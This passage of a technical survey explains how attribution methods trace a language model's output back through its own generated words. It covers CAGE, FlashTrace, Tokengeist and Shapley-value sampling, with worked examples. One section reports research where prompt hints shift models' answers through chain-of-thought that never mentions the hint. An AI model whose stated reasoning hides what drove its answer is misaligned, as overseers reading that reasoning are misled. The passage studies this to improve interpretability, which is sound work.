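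These two numbers add up to 0.71 rather than the total effect of 0.63 because the effect of "loyal" on the second word depends on the first word, an interaction like the term 2·x₁·x₂ from earlier. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) proves that, in general, the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change is to delete "loyal" while keeping the first words it produced, which raises the probability of "run" by 0.09, from 0.77 to 0.86. The total effect is therefore 0.72 − 0.09 = 0.63.

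### A hint that works through the model's reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured the direct and indirect effects of adding a hint to a model's prompt. They gave multiple-choice questions to models that write out their reasoning before they answer, then added a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. The hint always favoured an answer the model had not given on its own. To measure the direct effect, they put the hint in the prompt but kept the reasoning the model had written without it. To measure the indirect effect, they removed the hint but kept the reasoning the model had written with it. Both times they recorded how the probability of the hinted answer changed.

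Even when the reasoning never mentioned the professor's hint, the hint's indirect effect through that reasoning was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. The direct effect was larger for gemma-3-4b on two datasets, and the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on two. A hint in the prompt's metadata mostly acted directly, whereas black squares that marked an answer mostly acted through the reasoning. An attribution method that holds the reasoning fixed would therefore tend to miss most of the black squares' effect. For Qwen-3-32B, a larger model, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, meaning that the reasoning written with the hint made the hinted answer less likely.

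Zaman and Srivastava used another language model to judge whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, and they report that it had a precision of only 36% and a recall of 31%. The judge may therefore have missed some mentions of the hint, which would weaken the claim that reasoning can pass on a hint without mentioning it. The hint would still have acted through the generated text.

### How much credit goes to the model's own words

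In the experiment with OLMoE and 120 short questions described earlier, Nguyen also measured how Integrated Gradients divides its scores between the prompt and the generated prefix. The first column of the table shows each part's share of the total absolute score. The second column leaves out the template tokens, which mark where the parts of a conversation begin and end.

| Part of the input | Share of all scores | Share without template tokens |
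|---|---|---|
| Generated prefix | 29% | 45% |
| Question | 25% | 39% |
| System prompt (general instructions) | 10% | 16% |
| Template tokens | 36% | |

Much of the template's share went to the marker at the start of the text. According to Nguyen, this marker attracts the model's attention without carrying content. Among tokens that carry content, the model's own words received more credit than the question it was answering.

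Holding the generated prefix fixed changes how the prompt tokens rank, as the earlier comparison of the two settings showed, so removing the prefix's scores from the list doesn't turn the remaining scores into an explanation in terms of the prompt.

The 29% comes from one attribution method on one model, where it had large completeness errors. The answers were also very short, with no generated text before the first token and at most 15 generated tokens before the last. In an essay, or in the long reasoning that many models now write before they answer, most of the input at a late step is the model's own text, and that text's share of the credit could be much higher. Nguyen presents the figure only as a measurement on short answers.

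When an attribution method credits tokens the model has already generated, some of that credit can belong indirectly to the prompt that shaped them. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave the language model Qwen3-14B the captions of 1,024 images and asked it to imagine each scene. They then checked whether the model represented two captions as similar when a vision model represented the two images as similar. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the score was 0.184 when the language model's representations were averaged over the caption prompt and 0.410 when they were averaged over the generated tokens. The language model received no images, so the better match must come from the prompt and from what the model had learned in training. The generated text seems to repeat some of the prompt's content in a more usable form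 and to add information learned in training.

But the words need not carry that content. When Wang and colleagues inserted the phrase "Let me recall what I know" at the start of an answer, the match with the images rose sharply at that phrase, even though it doesn't describe any scene. A high score for such a phrase would be hard to interpret from its wording alone.

### The self-attribution fallacy

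Suppose someone finds an invented fact in a summary and runs an attribution method on the invented token. The words just before it in the summary get most of the credit, and the source document gets little. These scores don't show that the model made the fact up from its own words, without any influence from the document. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating credit given to the model's own tokens as an answer to a question about the prompt.

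The first version of "Dogs run" shows what is wrong with the conclusion. Explaining "run" by leave-one-out, with "Cats" as the baseline for "Dogs", gives "Dogs" a score of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and "loyal" a score of 0. Both scores are correct, yet deleting "loyal" would cut the chance of "run" from 0.86 to 0.14.

Nguyen accepts that the prefix deserves its high score, since the model did use those words to predict the next one, and sees the mistake only in how people read the score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues likewise let the task determine which tokens count as possible sources. Someone who wants to know why a model keeps building on its own errors needs the scores of the prefix. Nguyen points out that the two questions about the invented fact lead to different repairs, one to how the model generates text and the other to a passage in the document.

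To find that passage, Nguyen suggests holding the summary fixed up to the invented fact and scoring only the document. This assigns no credit to the prefix, but it still measures a direct effect, so "loyal" would again score 0 in the "Dogs run" example. Nguyen notes that such scores add up to the prompt's contribution given the prefix, not its full effect.

Suppose a document reports a factory fire and mentions no casualties, but a model's summary refers to "a fire that killed three workers". A number is likely after "a fire that killed" whatever the document contains, so an attribution method that holds those words fixed may give the document a score close to 0 for "three". It makes more sense to explain "killed", the first word that departs from the document. One can also delete the sentence about the fire and have the model write a new summary. If the new summary mentions neither the fire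 nor the deaths, that sentence was part of the cause of the error, although nothing in it is false. If the new summary still reports three deaths, the sentence probably had little influence on the claim, which is consistent with the low score.

### Did the word come from the picture or from the words before it?

The same question is easy to test in models that describe images, because the image can be removed. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) had LLaVA write a caption, then recalculated its token probabilities without the image. After the first words, the probabilities of many tokens hardly changed. *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (2024) found that as a caption gets longer, the image has less influence on the next token and the caption mentions more objects that aren't in the picture. *Countering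 the Over-Reliance Trap* (2026) reports the same pattern in a sample of 100 captions. The pattern alone doesn't prove that the image's fading influence causes the errors, since the later parts of a caption may also describe smaller and less certain details.

These comparisons hold the earlier words of the caption fixed, so they measure only the picture's direct effect. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example caption "A cat is perched on a banana tree with green bananas and leaves". After "banana", the word "tree" may be likely even without the picture, but without the picture the model would be unlikely to have written "banana". A small change in the probability of "tree" therefore means the picture adds little at that step, but the picture may still be the reason the tree is in the caption.

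Leaving out the influence that passes through generated words can change an explanation a great deal. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) show a picture of an officer whose cap is important for the model's answer. When they score only direct contributions, the cap ranks 164th among the image's 176 patches. It rises to 51st when they follow the single strongest path through generated words such as "wearing" and "badge", and to 2nd when they add up all the paths. This is one example chosen to illustrate their method, and adding up paths is not the same as having the model write a new answer without the cap.

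Removing the whole image can also give a wrong estimate of the direct effect. Chen and colleagues point out that a token's probability may rise and then fall as more of the image becomes visible. Suppose it is 0.5 with no image, then 0.7, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 as four regions appear one after another. Comparing the full image with no image gives a difference of 0, although the regions clearly matter. They therefore add the regions in order of importance and sum how far the probability lies above its lowest value at each step. In this example the sum is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.8. A token that doesn't depend on the image would get 0.

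They also show that a false statement about a picture need not come from the words the model has already generated. For yes-or-no questions about objects, they explained the first token of the answer, which has no generated words before it. In one case, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered that a photograph contained a snowboard, and the method traced the error to a surfboard in the image.

Earlier words can also distort the heatmap of a later word. In an example from *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (2025), the heatmap for "fork" also highlights image regions for "plate", a word that came earlier in the text. *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026) explains that the internal state behind each new token already contains information from the image, the prompt and all earlier tokens. The Token Activation Map method estimates this interference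 from the earlier words' heatmaps and subtracts it. The corrected map is better for locating the fork in the image. But if the model mentioned a fork partly because it had just mentioned a plate, the subtraction removes that influence from the explanation.

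## Can influence be traced back through the model's own words?

When a model reasons at length before it answers, most of the attribution for the answer goes to the reasoning, and the prompt's scores become less useful. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured this with Qwen-3 8B on a task whose relevant words they knew in advance. The model had to follow a chain of assignments scattered through a long text, such as X1 = 7 in one place and X2 = X1 in another. They ranked the prompt tokens by attribution score, and the top tenth contained 26% of the relevant tokens when the model answered at once and 9% when it reasoned first. The share of attribution that went to the model's own tokens rose from about 80% to over 90%.

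A random ranking would put about 10% of the relevant tokens in the top tenth, so 9% is no better than chance. The ranking left out the model's own tokens, so if the shift of credit to the reasoning had reduced every prompt token's credit by the same fraction, their order would not have changed. The relevant tokens must have lost a larger fraction than the others, probably because the reasoning had already repeated the values needed for the answer.

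The comparison uses only one example, though, and Pan and colleagues name different attribution methods for it in the main text and the appendix. Their larger experiment, with 100 examples per task, supports part of the claim. On chains of assignments, five older methods recovered between 1% and 25% of the relevant tokens after the model had reasoned. Every answer in that experiment followed some reasoning, so the results don't show how much better the methods would have done without reasoning.

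### Adding up credit over all paths

Walker and Ewetz propose to follow the credit further back. Their method, CAGE, has four steps:

1. Apply any attribution method to every generated token. This gives a table with a row for each generated token and a column for each token before it.
2. Replace negative scores with 0.
3. Divide each row by its sum, so that it contains shares that add up to 1.
4. Wherever a share falls on a generated token, pass it on to the tokens which that token drew on. Multiply the shares along each path and add up the paths.

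Take a prompt with two tokens, p1 and p2, and an output with two tokens, g1 and g2. After step 3, the table might look like this:

| | p1 | p2 | g1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| g2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

p1 and p2 each get 0.1 in direct credit for g2. But g2 depended mostly on g1, which depended mostly on p1. The path through g1 adds 0.8 · 0.8 = 0.64 to p1 and 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.16 to p2, so the traced credit is 0.74 for p1 and 0.26 for p2.

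For longer outputs, matrix algebra does the same sum. Let A be the table of shares, written as a square matrix with a row of zeros for each prompt token. The entries of A² add up all paths of two steps, those of A³ all paths of three steps, and so on:

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends by itself because a token can draw only on earlier ones. The result also has a simple reading as a random walk. Start at g2 and keep stepping back to an earlier token, with the shares as probabilities, until a step lands in the prompt. The traced credit of a prompt token is the probability of ending there, which is why the credits of all the prompt tokens add up to 1.

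To save computation, Walker and Ewetz work with sentences instead of tokens. In one example, a model had to list three of five facts and listed the second, third and fifth. For the last two sentences of the list, direct credit went to the third and fifth facts, and tracing added the second. They interpret this as the model keeping track of what it has already listed. That may be right, but tracing credits the second fact whenever the later sentences draw on the list's first sentence for any reason.

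### How much better are the traced scores?

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and compared it with adding up direct credit. In one test, they used arithmetic questions with irrelevant sentences inserted among the real ones. They measured attribution coverage, the fraction of real sentences that receive between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. With four real sentences, that range is 1/8 to 3/8.

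CAGE won 17 of 20 comparisons and raised coverage by 40% on average. The gain depends heavily on the attribution method used in step 1, averaging about 87% for leave-one-out and ReAGent and about 9% for the other three. Results vary a lot from question to question, with standard deviations mostly between 0.23 and 0.31 on scores between 0.15 and 0.64. But each comparison used 250 or 500 questions, so the averages are precise enough that the big gains can't be chance.

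A larger problem is that coverage also rewards methods that don't distinguish relevant sentences from irrelevant ones. Suppose a prompt has four real sentences with three irrelevant ones between them. A method that spread the credit evenly over all seven would give each 1/7, which lies between 1/8 and 3/8, so its coverage would be perfect. Tracing averages many rows of the table, which tends to even out the credit, and some of the gain could come from that alone.

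CAGE also won all 120 deletion tests, which remove the highest-scored sentences of the prompt first and record how far the probability of the original output falls. The gains were smaller, 11% to 16% on average, and a few were negligible. But these results are better evidence that tracing improves the ranking, because a method can't win a deletion test by spreading its scores evenly, which leaves the sentences unranked.

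### Tracing long reasoning at a lower cost

Going back one step through a thousand reasoning tokens takes a thousand attribution runs if each token needs its own. Pan and colleagues designed their method, FlashTrace, to explain a whole span of tokens in one run. It relies on how attention works in a language model. In each attention head, an earlier token j contributes αᵢⱼ · vⱼ to a later token i, where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and vⱼ is a vector that depends only on token j. The contribution of j to a whole span is therefore

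vⱼ · Σᵢ αᵢⱼ,

so the program can add up the weights first and handle the vector once. If three tokens in the span give an earlier token the weights 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, its total contribution is 0.6 · vⱼ.

FlashTrace then scores the contribution Z by how much the span's summed vector Y would shrink without it. The score is ‖Y‖₁ − ‖Y − Z‖₁, or 0 if that is negative, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. With Y = (3, 1) and Z = (2, 0), the score is 4 − 2 = 2.

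Adding up the vectors before scoring can hide a contribution. Suppose the span has a second token with the vector (−3, 1), which also receives (2, 0). The two tokens score 2 and 0 separately, but adding their vectors first makes Y (0, 2) and Z (4, 0), which gives a score of 0. Pan and colleagues mention this kind of cancellation as a caveat and say they did not see it harm their results.

To trace credit back, FlashTrace repeats the run. The first run explains the answer. The second explains the reasoning, with each reasoning token weighted by the credit it received in the first. If w⁽ᵏ⁾ is the credit of the prompt tokens after k steps back and ρₖ is the share that fell on the reasoning, the final scores are

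w⁽⁰⁾ + ρ₀ · w⁽¹⁾ + ρ₀ρ₁ · w⁽²⁾ + …

In the four-token example, ρ₀ is 0.8 and one step back gives 0.74 and 0.26, the same as CAGE. In longer reasoning, one step doesn't trace all the credit back to the prompt. If 90% of the credit goes to the reasoning each time, one step back assigns 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19 of the credit to the prompt and leaves 0.81 in the reasoning. Pan and colleagues nevertheless used a single step in their main experiments.

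For a span of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while the fastest older method, Information Flow Routes, took over 38 minutes. The advantage depends on the length of the span. On questions about a 2,048-token text, the times were 3.6 and 5.1 seconds. FlashTrace also recovered far more of the relevant tokens on chains of assignments:

| Chain | Leave-one-out | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Information Flow Routes | FlashTrace |
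|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps, with 3 parallel chains | 6% | 21% | 14% | 70% |
| 4 steps | 3% | 23% | 25% | 76% |
| 6 steps | 5% | 20% | 20% | 66% |
| 10 steps | 1% | 17% | 16% | 51% |

On easier tasks, where the model only had to look up values, the gap was smaller and sometimes disappeared.

It is less clear that tracing produced these gains. Pan and colleagues varied the number of steps traced back on MorehopQA, a set of multi-step questions. In a deletion test where lower is better, FlashTrace scored 0.127 without tracing, 0.128 with one step and 0.133 with three. On a second version of the test, one step improved the score slightly, from 0.209 to 0.205. There is almost no difference between these scores with and without the first step, although the paper says that step improves faithfulness significantly. Information Flow Routes, which uses the same kind of score for one token at a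 time, got 0.146 and 0.228 on the two versions, so nearly all of FlashTrace's advantage on this dataset was present without tracing. Running the same comparison on the chains of assignments would show whether tracing matters more there.

The deletion tests are also easier for a method that looks at the reasoning, because they measure the probability of the reasoning and the answer together, while Pan and colleagues applied the older methods to the answer alone. In the earlier example, a prompt with the word "loyal" leads to "Dogs run". If we explain only "run", direct attribution gives "loyal" no credit, while tracing gives it all the credit. Deleting "loyal" lowers the probability of the whole text from 0.855 to 0.095, so the traced ranking scores better. But re-scoring the whole text would also have put "loyal" first, without tracing.

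Pan and colleagues identify two situations in which FlashTrace does badly. When the evidence is spread over many tokens that each contribute a little, none of them stands out. FlashTrace can also give tokens that only format or connect the text more credit than their meaning warrants.

### Conversations with tools

An AI agent handling a customer's request may exchange dozens of messages with the customer and with software tools, so most of its input is earlier conversation. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline's assistant that tells a customer "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". Ordinary attribution gives the highest score to the message just before, in which a tool confirms the cancellation without mentioning insurance. The claim came from an earlier message in which the assistant had concluded that the customer was eligible, based on a health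 problem the customer had mentioned and an insurance entry in the booking.

Their method, also called Tokengeist, works backwards one message at a time. It scores the sentences of all earlier messages, gives each message the score of its best sentence, and keeps up to three messages. If one of them came from the assistant, the method repeats these steps for that message. If it came from a tool, a fixed rule leads to the assistant message that called the tool. The search stops at user messages and system instructions, or after eight steps. Finally, at each message, the method drops the links that score less than 85% of the strongest one.

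Tokengeist returns a graph of which messages depend on which others, rather than a share of credit for each source. It does not multiply scores from different steps, so it avoids one assumption that CAGE and FlashTrace make.

Tang and colleagues tested it on 685 conversations from two collections, ConFETTI and TauBench. With average attention as the scoring method, the share of original sources found rose from 11–38% to 82–94%, depending on the model and the collection. The table gives averages over four small open models. "Links" is a score out of 100 for agreement with a reference graph, and both missing and extra links lower it.

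| Method | Links, ConFETTI | Sources found, ConFETTI | Links, TauBench | Sources found, TauBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, single pass | 38 | 34% | 19 | 15% |
| Attention, single pass with the tool rule | 57 | 52% | 30 | 16% |
| Attention, Tokengeist | 70 | 92% | 53 | 87% |
| Text similarity, single pass | 27 | 59% | 10 | 40% |
| Text similarity, Tokengeist | 37 | 81% | 15 | 77% |

The last two rows make the headline result less impressive. Text similarity compares the wording of two passages without using anything from inside the model, yet it finds 77% of the sources on TauBench when combined with Tokengeist. A search that usually continues until it reaches a user's message will find many original sources, whatever method guides it. Finding the right links is harder, and attention does much better at this than similarity. ContextCite also does much better than similarity, scoring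 66 on ConFETTI and 49 on TauBench when combined with Tokengeist.

Distance could also explain why a single pass misses old sources, since models often make poor use of text far back in a long conversation. To test this, Tang and colleagues compared sources at similar distances. Among ConFETTI sources at most four messages back, a single pass found 65% of those one link from the claim, but only 30% of those two or three links away. Tokengeist found about 90% of each group. So intermediate messages cause a single pass to miss sources, even recent ones.

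The reference graphs, however, don't record what caused the model to write its claim. Language models drew them, and Tang and colleagues checked samples and resolved disagreements. The researchers say that agreement with these graphs is not agreement with the model's internal causal graph. The TauBench conversations came from GPT-4.1, while the attention weights came from other models reading the transcript. The results therefore concern where a claim's information can be found in the conversation, which may be enough for someone checking whether a refund was really due. The gain from tracing also held in a smaller test where each model explained messages it had written.

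### Images and text together

Yuan and colleagues apply path-summing to models that reason about pictures. Their method, VTRACE, is the one that moved the officer's cap from 164th to 2nd place among the image patches. Like CAGE, it adds up all paths, but it divides the whole table by its largest entry instead of dividing each row by its sum. It also multiplies a path of τ steps by γ^τ, where γ sets how much long paths count.

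VTRACE also corrects an imbalance between image and text. When Yuan and colleagues ranked image patches and words together with older methods, answer letters and punctuation often ranked above the part of the picture that the question was about. VTRACE first subtracts the average contribution of all image tokens from each image token, and does the same for text. It then measures how far the log-probability of the response falls without the image, without the text and without both, and uses Shapley values to split this last drop between image and text. If the drops are 4, 6 and 12, the image's value is ½ · (4 + 12 − 6) = 5 and the text's is ½ · (6 + 12 − 4) = 7, so VTRACE rescales the scores to give the image patches 5/12 of the credit.

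Yuan and colleagues report that, across six sets of visual questions, VTRACE improved the deletion test by 18.0% and the reverse test, which puts the top-ranked tokens back, by 7.1%. Those figures come from ranking image and text together, where the rescaling helps, and the rescaling uses the same quantity that the tests measure. The image-only tests are a fairer comparison, because rescaling all the patches by one factor doesn't change their order. On one set of questions, MMStar, VTRACE kept a smaller advantage in the image-only deletion test, scoring 0.352 against 0.384 for the best older method.

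### Is a share of credit a causal effect?

Walker and Ewetz call CAGE a "structured abstraction" and say it is not a direct interpretation of the model's computation. They defend its linear propagation by pointing out that methods such as LIME and Integrated Gradients also simplify a model to something linear. But tracing repeats the simplification at every step, and the errors can build up.

Turning scores into shares discards their size. In the "Dogs run" example, the second word is "run" with probability 0.95 after "Dogs" and 0.05 after "Cats", and "loyal" raises the overall chance of "run" by 0.72. If those probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, the first word would hardly matter, and the effect of "loyal" would fall to 0.016. But "Dogs" would still be the only direct influence on "run", so its share would still be 1, and CAGE would attribute "run" entirely to "loyal" in both cases.

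Dropping negative scores can cause an error even if everything is linear. Suppose a model first computes g1 = p1 and then

g2 = p2 + 3·g1 − 3·p1.

At p1 = p2 = 1, g2 is 1. Setting p1 to 0 also sets g1 to 0 but leaves g2 at 1, so p1 has no effect on g2. For g2, gradient times input gives direct scores of 3 to g1, 1 to p2 and −3 to p1. After steps 2 and 3 of CAGE, g1 has a share of 0.75, p2 has 0.25 and p1 has 0. The share of g1 then passes to p1, which ends up with 0.75 of the credit for g2 despite having no effect on it.

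If the signs and sizes were kept, the paths in this example would add up correctly, to −3 + 3 · 1 = 0 for p1 and 1 for p2. Walker and Ewetz tried this on real models and found that the values could explode or keep switching sign. For leave-one-out scores on Qwen 3 8B, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.241 with direct credit, 0.214 with tracing on the raw scores and 0.186 with the full method. They conclude that relaxing the rules always makes the result worse, which is too strong, since scores from attention combined with Integrated Gradients did slightly better without the division by row sums (0.346 against 0.351). The simplification still seems useful in practice, though it can give the wrong answer in a case as simple as the example above.

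Tracing can also misassign credit when one piece of text carries several kinds of information. Suppose a prompt contains the instruction "Reason in French" and a document that names the capital of France. The model writes "La capitale est Paris" and then answers "Paris". Most words of the reasoning sentence depend on the instruction, so the instruction might get 0.8 of that sentence's credit and the document 0.2. If the answer draws only on the sentence, tracing gives the instruction 0.8 of the credit for "Paris", although the answer would have been the same in English. Scoring tokens instead of sentences helps here, because the answer draws on the name and not on "La", but it multiplies the size of the table. Tokengeist has the same problem because, after the first step, it explains whole messages, including the parts that had nothing to do with the claim.

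### Is the fault in the first-order approximation?

Pramanik and colleagues (2026) instead blame the first-order approximation that gradient methods use. Their method, HETA, also uses second derivatives, which describe how each feature's gradient changes as the features change. The table of all second derivatives is called the Hessian.

For the function x₁ + 2·x₁·x₂, the gradients at (1, 1) add up to 5, but setting both features to 0 lowers the output by only 3. The second derivative for the pair is 2, and subtracting it corrects the estimate to 5 − 2 = 3.

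But second derivatives don't solve the problem of the model's own words. With "Dogs" held fixed in the first version of the example, the probability of "run" doesn't depend on "loyal", so every derivative with respect to "loyal" is 0. A method could therefore fix the approximation completely and still miss all influence that passes through a change of words. Second derivatives don't help on a flat stretch either. The earlier function that rises until x = 1 and then stays level has first and second derivatives of 0 at x = 2.

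In Yuan and colleagues' comparison on MMStar, with image and text ranked together, HETA had a deletion score of 0.245 (lower is better), against 0.222 for Information Flow Routes, 0.204 for FlashTrace and 0.180 for VTRACE. This suggests that second derivatives were less useful than tracing on that task. It is weak evidence about HETA in general, because Yuan and colleagues developed a competing method and used models that read images.

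### Rewriting a reasoning step

CAGE, FlashTrace and VTRACE analyze the text as the model wrote it. Their tables have a row for "Dogs" but none for "Cats", so they can't show what the model would have done after a different first word. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan et al., 2025) instead measures the effect of a reasoning step by regeneration. It keeps everything before the step, has the model write that step and the rest again many times, and compares the answers with those the model gives when the step is kept. If 90 of 100 continuations reach a certain answer with the step and 40 of 100 reach it when the model rewrites the step, the step raises the chance of that answer by about 50 percentage points.

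This does not assume that credit flows linearly. Negative effects need no special treatment, because a step that makes the answer less likely gets a negative number.

The result depends on which rewrites are counted. In the "Dogs run" example, keeping "Dogs" gives "run" a probability of 0.95. If the model rewrites the first word, it picks "Dogs" again nine times out of ten, and the probability of "run" averages 0.86 across all rewrites, so "Dogs" adds only 0.09. If we count only the rewrites that start with another word, the probability is 0.05 and "Dogs" adds 0.90. The 0.09 measures how much it mattered that this step came out as it did, while the 0.90 measures how much the later text depends on the step's content. For reasoning in full sentences, someone must also decide when a rewritten step says something different, which brings back the problem of comparing meanings.

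Regeneration can also show no effect for a step that the model used to reach its answer. If the model fails to carry a digit in one rewrite but corrects the mistake two lines later, it still reaches the right answer. The original step may still be the right place to look when checking how the model reached the original answer, and tracing would point to it.

Regeneration also takes a lot of compute. A chain of 50 sentences with 100 continuations each requires 5,000 continuations, many of them hundreds of tokens long, and that only covers the model's own steps. Finding the prompt's influence also requires changing parts of the prompt and rerunning the reasoning from the start. Tokengeist, by comparison, needs about a second per claim with average attention, so it can pick out a few candidate messages in a long conversation. Removing those messages one at a time and regenerating the answer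 would then show whether any of them affects the answer.

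## What is explained when the output is drawn at random?

When a model samples its output, the same prompt can produce a different text each time. If someone removes a word from the prompt and generates a new text, the difference from the old one is partly due to the missing word and partly due to chance. To deal with this, an attribution method can explain the distribution over all possible outputs, the average of some score over that distribution, or the one output that the user saw.

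Suppose a model grades essays from 1 to 5. With the word "balanced" in its prompt, it always gives a certain essay a 3. Without the word, it gives the essay a 1 or a 5 with equal probability. The average grade is 3 either way, but the word changes the distribution completely. The student who got a 3 would have got a 1 or a 5 without the word, and the probabilities alone don't determine which.

### Re-scoring needs no draws

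Re-scoring a given text involves no sampling. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* also defines the absence of a prompt token without sampling, by averaging the probability of the response over every token that could stand in that place, weighted by each token's probability given the rest of the prompt. This is the conditional definition of a missing feature described earlier, with the language model supplying the probabilities.

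Chance still affects which text gets explained. In the earlier example, the word "loyal" raised the probability of "Dogs" from 0.1 to 0.9 and scored 2.20 for the text "Dogs run". Another user with the same prompt might have received "Cats nap", for which "loyal" scores log(0.095/0.855) = −2.20. The average score over all the texts the model could write with "loyal" in the prompt is 0.9 · 2.20 − 0.1 · 2.20 = 1.76. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions over texts with and without "loyal", so it measures how much the word changes the whole distribution.

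### Shapley values with a random payoff

When the model regenerates its answer, the payoff v(S) in the Shapley formula becomes random. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines how this affects the properties of Shapley values. The paper's program sends the model a prompt with only the features in S and turns the answer into a number, for example its similarity to the answer to the full prompt. It can also average this number over several answers.

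Completeness depends on intermediate terms cancelling. If feature A is added first and B second, their gains are v(A) − v(∅) and v(A, B) − v(A). These gains sum to v(A, B) − v(∅) only if v(A) has the same value in both.

Suppose the payoff is 0.2 for the empty prompt, 0.8 for A alone, 0.5 for B alone and 1 for both. Then the scores are

A: ½ · (0.8 − 0.2) + ½ · (1 − 0.5) = 0.55

B: ½ · (0.5 − 0.2) + ½ · (1 − 0.8) = 0.25

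and they add up to 0.80, which is 1 − 0.2. Now suppose the program runs the model again to compute B's score, and this time A alone gives 0.6. B's score rises to 0.35 and the sum to 0.90, so the scores no longer add up to the change in payoff.

Naudot and colleagues compare four methods by completeness, symmetry and the null-player axiom. Symmetry requires equal scores for two features that make the same difference to every set of other features. The null-player axiom requires a score of 0 for a feature that never makes a difference. The table shows which properties they say each method has.

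| Method | Source of the payoffs | Completeness | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values with redraws | a new run for every term | no | yes | yes |
| Shapley values with a cache | one stored result for every set of features | yes | yes | yes |
| Sliding window | sets that differ only in a few neighbouring features | no | no | yes |
| Leave-one-out | the full prompt and the prompt without one feature | no | yes | yes |

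The sliding window fails even without randomness. In their example with four features, the payoff is 2 for all four together, 1 for a and b alone or b and c alone, and 0 for every other set, so a and c are interchangeable. With a window of two features and the other two always present, the scores are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5. They add up to 3.25 instead of 2, and a and c get different scores. (The paper gives ½, ½, ¼ and 0, apparently because the calculation leaves out the features outside the window. Both properties fail either way.)

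In a small experiment, Naudot and colleagues gave gpt-4.1-mini a list of a patient's symptoms, treating each symptom as a feature, and asked for the likely disease. They used a temperature of 0.2, which strongly favors the most probable tokens, and compared each method's scores with Shapley values from independent redraws. As the number of symptoms changed, agreement was most stable for the cached Shapley version and fluctuated for leave-one-out. A sliding window of three symptoms was between the two in stability. The time needed grew exponentially for both Shapley versions and roughly linearly for the other two methods.

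The redrawn Shapley values are noisy, so disagreement with them doesn't show that another method is wrong. Shapley values computed from many answers per set would be a better standard. Naudot and colleagues used only one model and describe the experiments mainly as an illustration of their theory.

### Does an irrelevant feature get a score of 0?

According to the table, every method satisfies the null-player axiom. But the proof for redrawn payoffs assumes that adding the feature never changes the payoff the program observes. Naudot and colleagues call this an "if observed, then guaranteed" property. With random outputs, a feature can be irrelevant and still fail this condition.

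Suppose the payoff is 0 or 1 with equal chance, whatever the prompt contains. If the program draws one payoff with a feature and one without it, the two differ half the time, and the feature gets a leave-one-out score of 1 or −1. With 50 draws on each side, each average has a standard deviation of 0.5/√50, or about 0.07, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.1. Reducing the latter to 0.01 takes 5,000 draws per side. Shapley values average such differences over many sets of features, which reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. The noise also violates symmetry, because two features with identical effects will usually get somewhat different scores.

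Caching the sampled outputs makes the scores add up again, but it also preserves the random variation in those samples. If a prompt's only feature is irrelevant, the cache might still hold a 0 for the prompt without it and a 1 for the prompt with it. The feature then gets a score of 1, completeness holds because 1 − 0 = 1, and every later calculation from the same cache gives the same result. The scores satisfy the null-player axiom only with respect to the stored numbers, not the model's behavior. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make the model seem "less stochastic" than it is in use.

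A better target is the expected payoff, the average over all the answers the model could give. Each set of features has exactly one expected payoff, so Shapley values computed from these payoffs satisfy all three properties, and an irrelevant feature gets 0. The program can only estimate these Shapley values from a sample. Naudot and colleagues say that repeated sampling does not restore completeness. If the program redraws every payoff, the estimates do not add up exactly, but the error shrinks as the number of draws grows.

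Averaging several answers for each set before caching also makes the scores add up exactly. With ten features there are 1,024 sets, and the calculation uses each set ten times, so drawing a new answer each time takes 10,240 runs. The same number of runs is enough to draw ten answers for every set, then store and reuse their average. Each score then has a tenth of the variance. The scores still need a margin of error, because the cached averages don't show how much noise is left.

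Training is another source of randomness, because retraining a model can produce different attributions. Sarpong and Commey ask whether an attribution should therefore be a distribution over scores, and what that distribution would mean.

### Would this answer have been different?

A user may want to know whether the answer on the screen would have changed without a certain word in the prompt. An average over many runs doesn't show this. To find out, one has to separate the sampler's random numbers from the model's calculations, then remove the word and run the model again with the same random numbers.

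The Gumbel-max trick makes this separation possible. The sampler draws a random number for each token from the Gumbel distribution, adds it to the token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. This method selects each token with exactly its original probability.

Suppose tokens A and B have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and removing a word from the prompt changes these to 0.3 and 0.7. The table shows two runs that both produced A.

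| Noise for A and B | Totals with the word | Output | Totals without the word | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.3 | −0.31 and −0.62 | A | −1.00 and −0.06 | B |
| 2.0 and 0 | 1.49 and −0.92 | A | 0.80 and −0.36 | A |

The word made a difference in the first run but not in the second, although both had the same prompt and output. Half of all runs that produce A would switch to B. If the sampler drew fresh noise instead, it would pick B 70% of the time.

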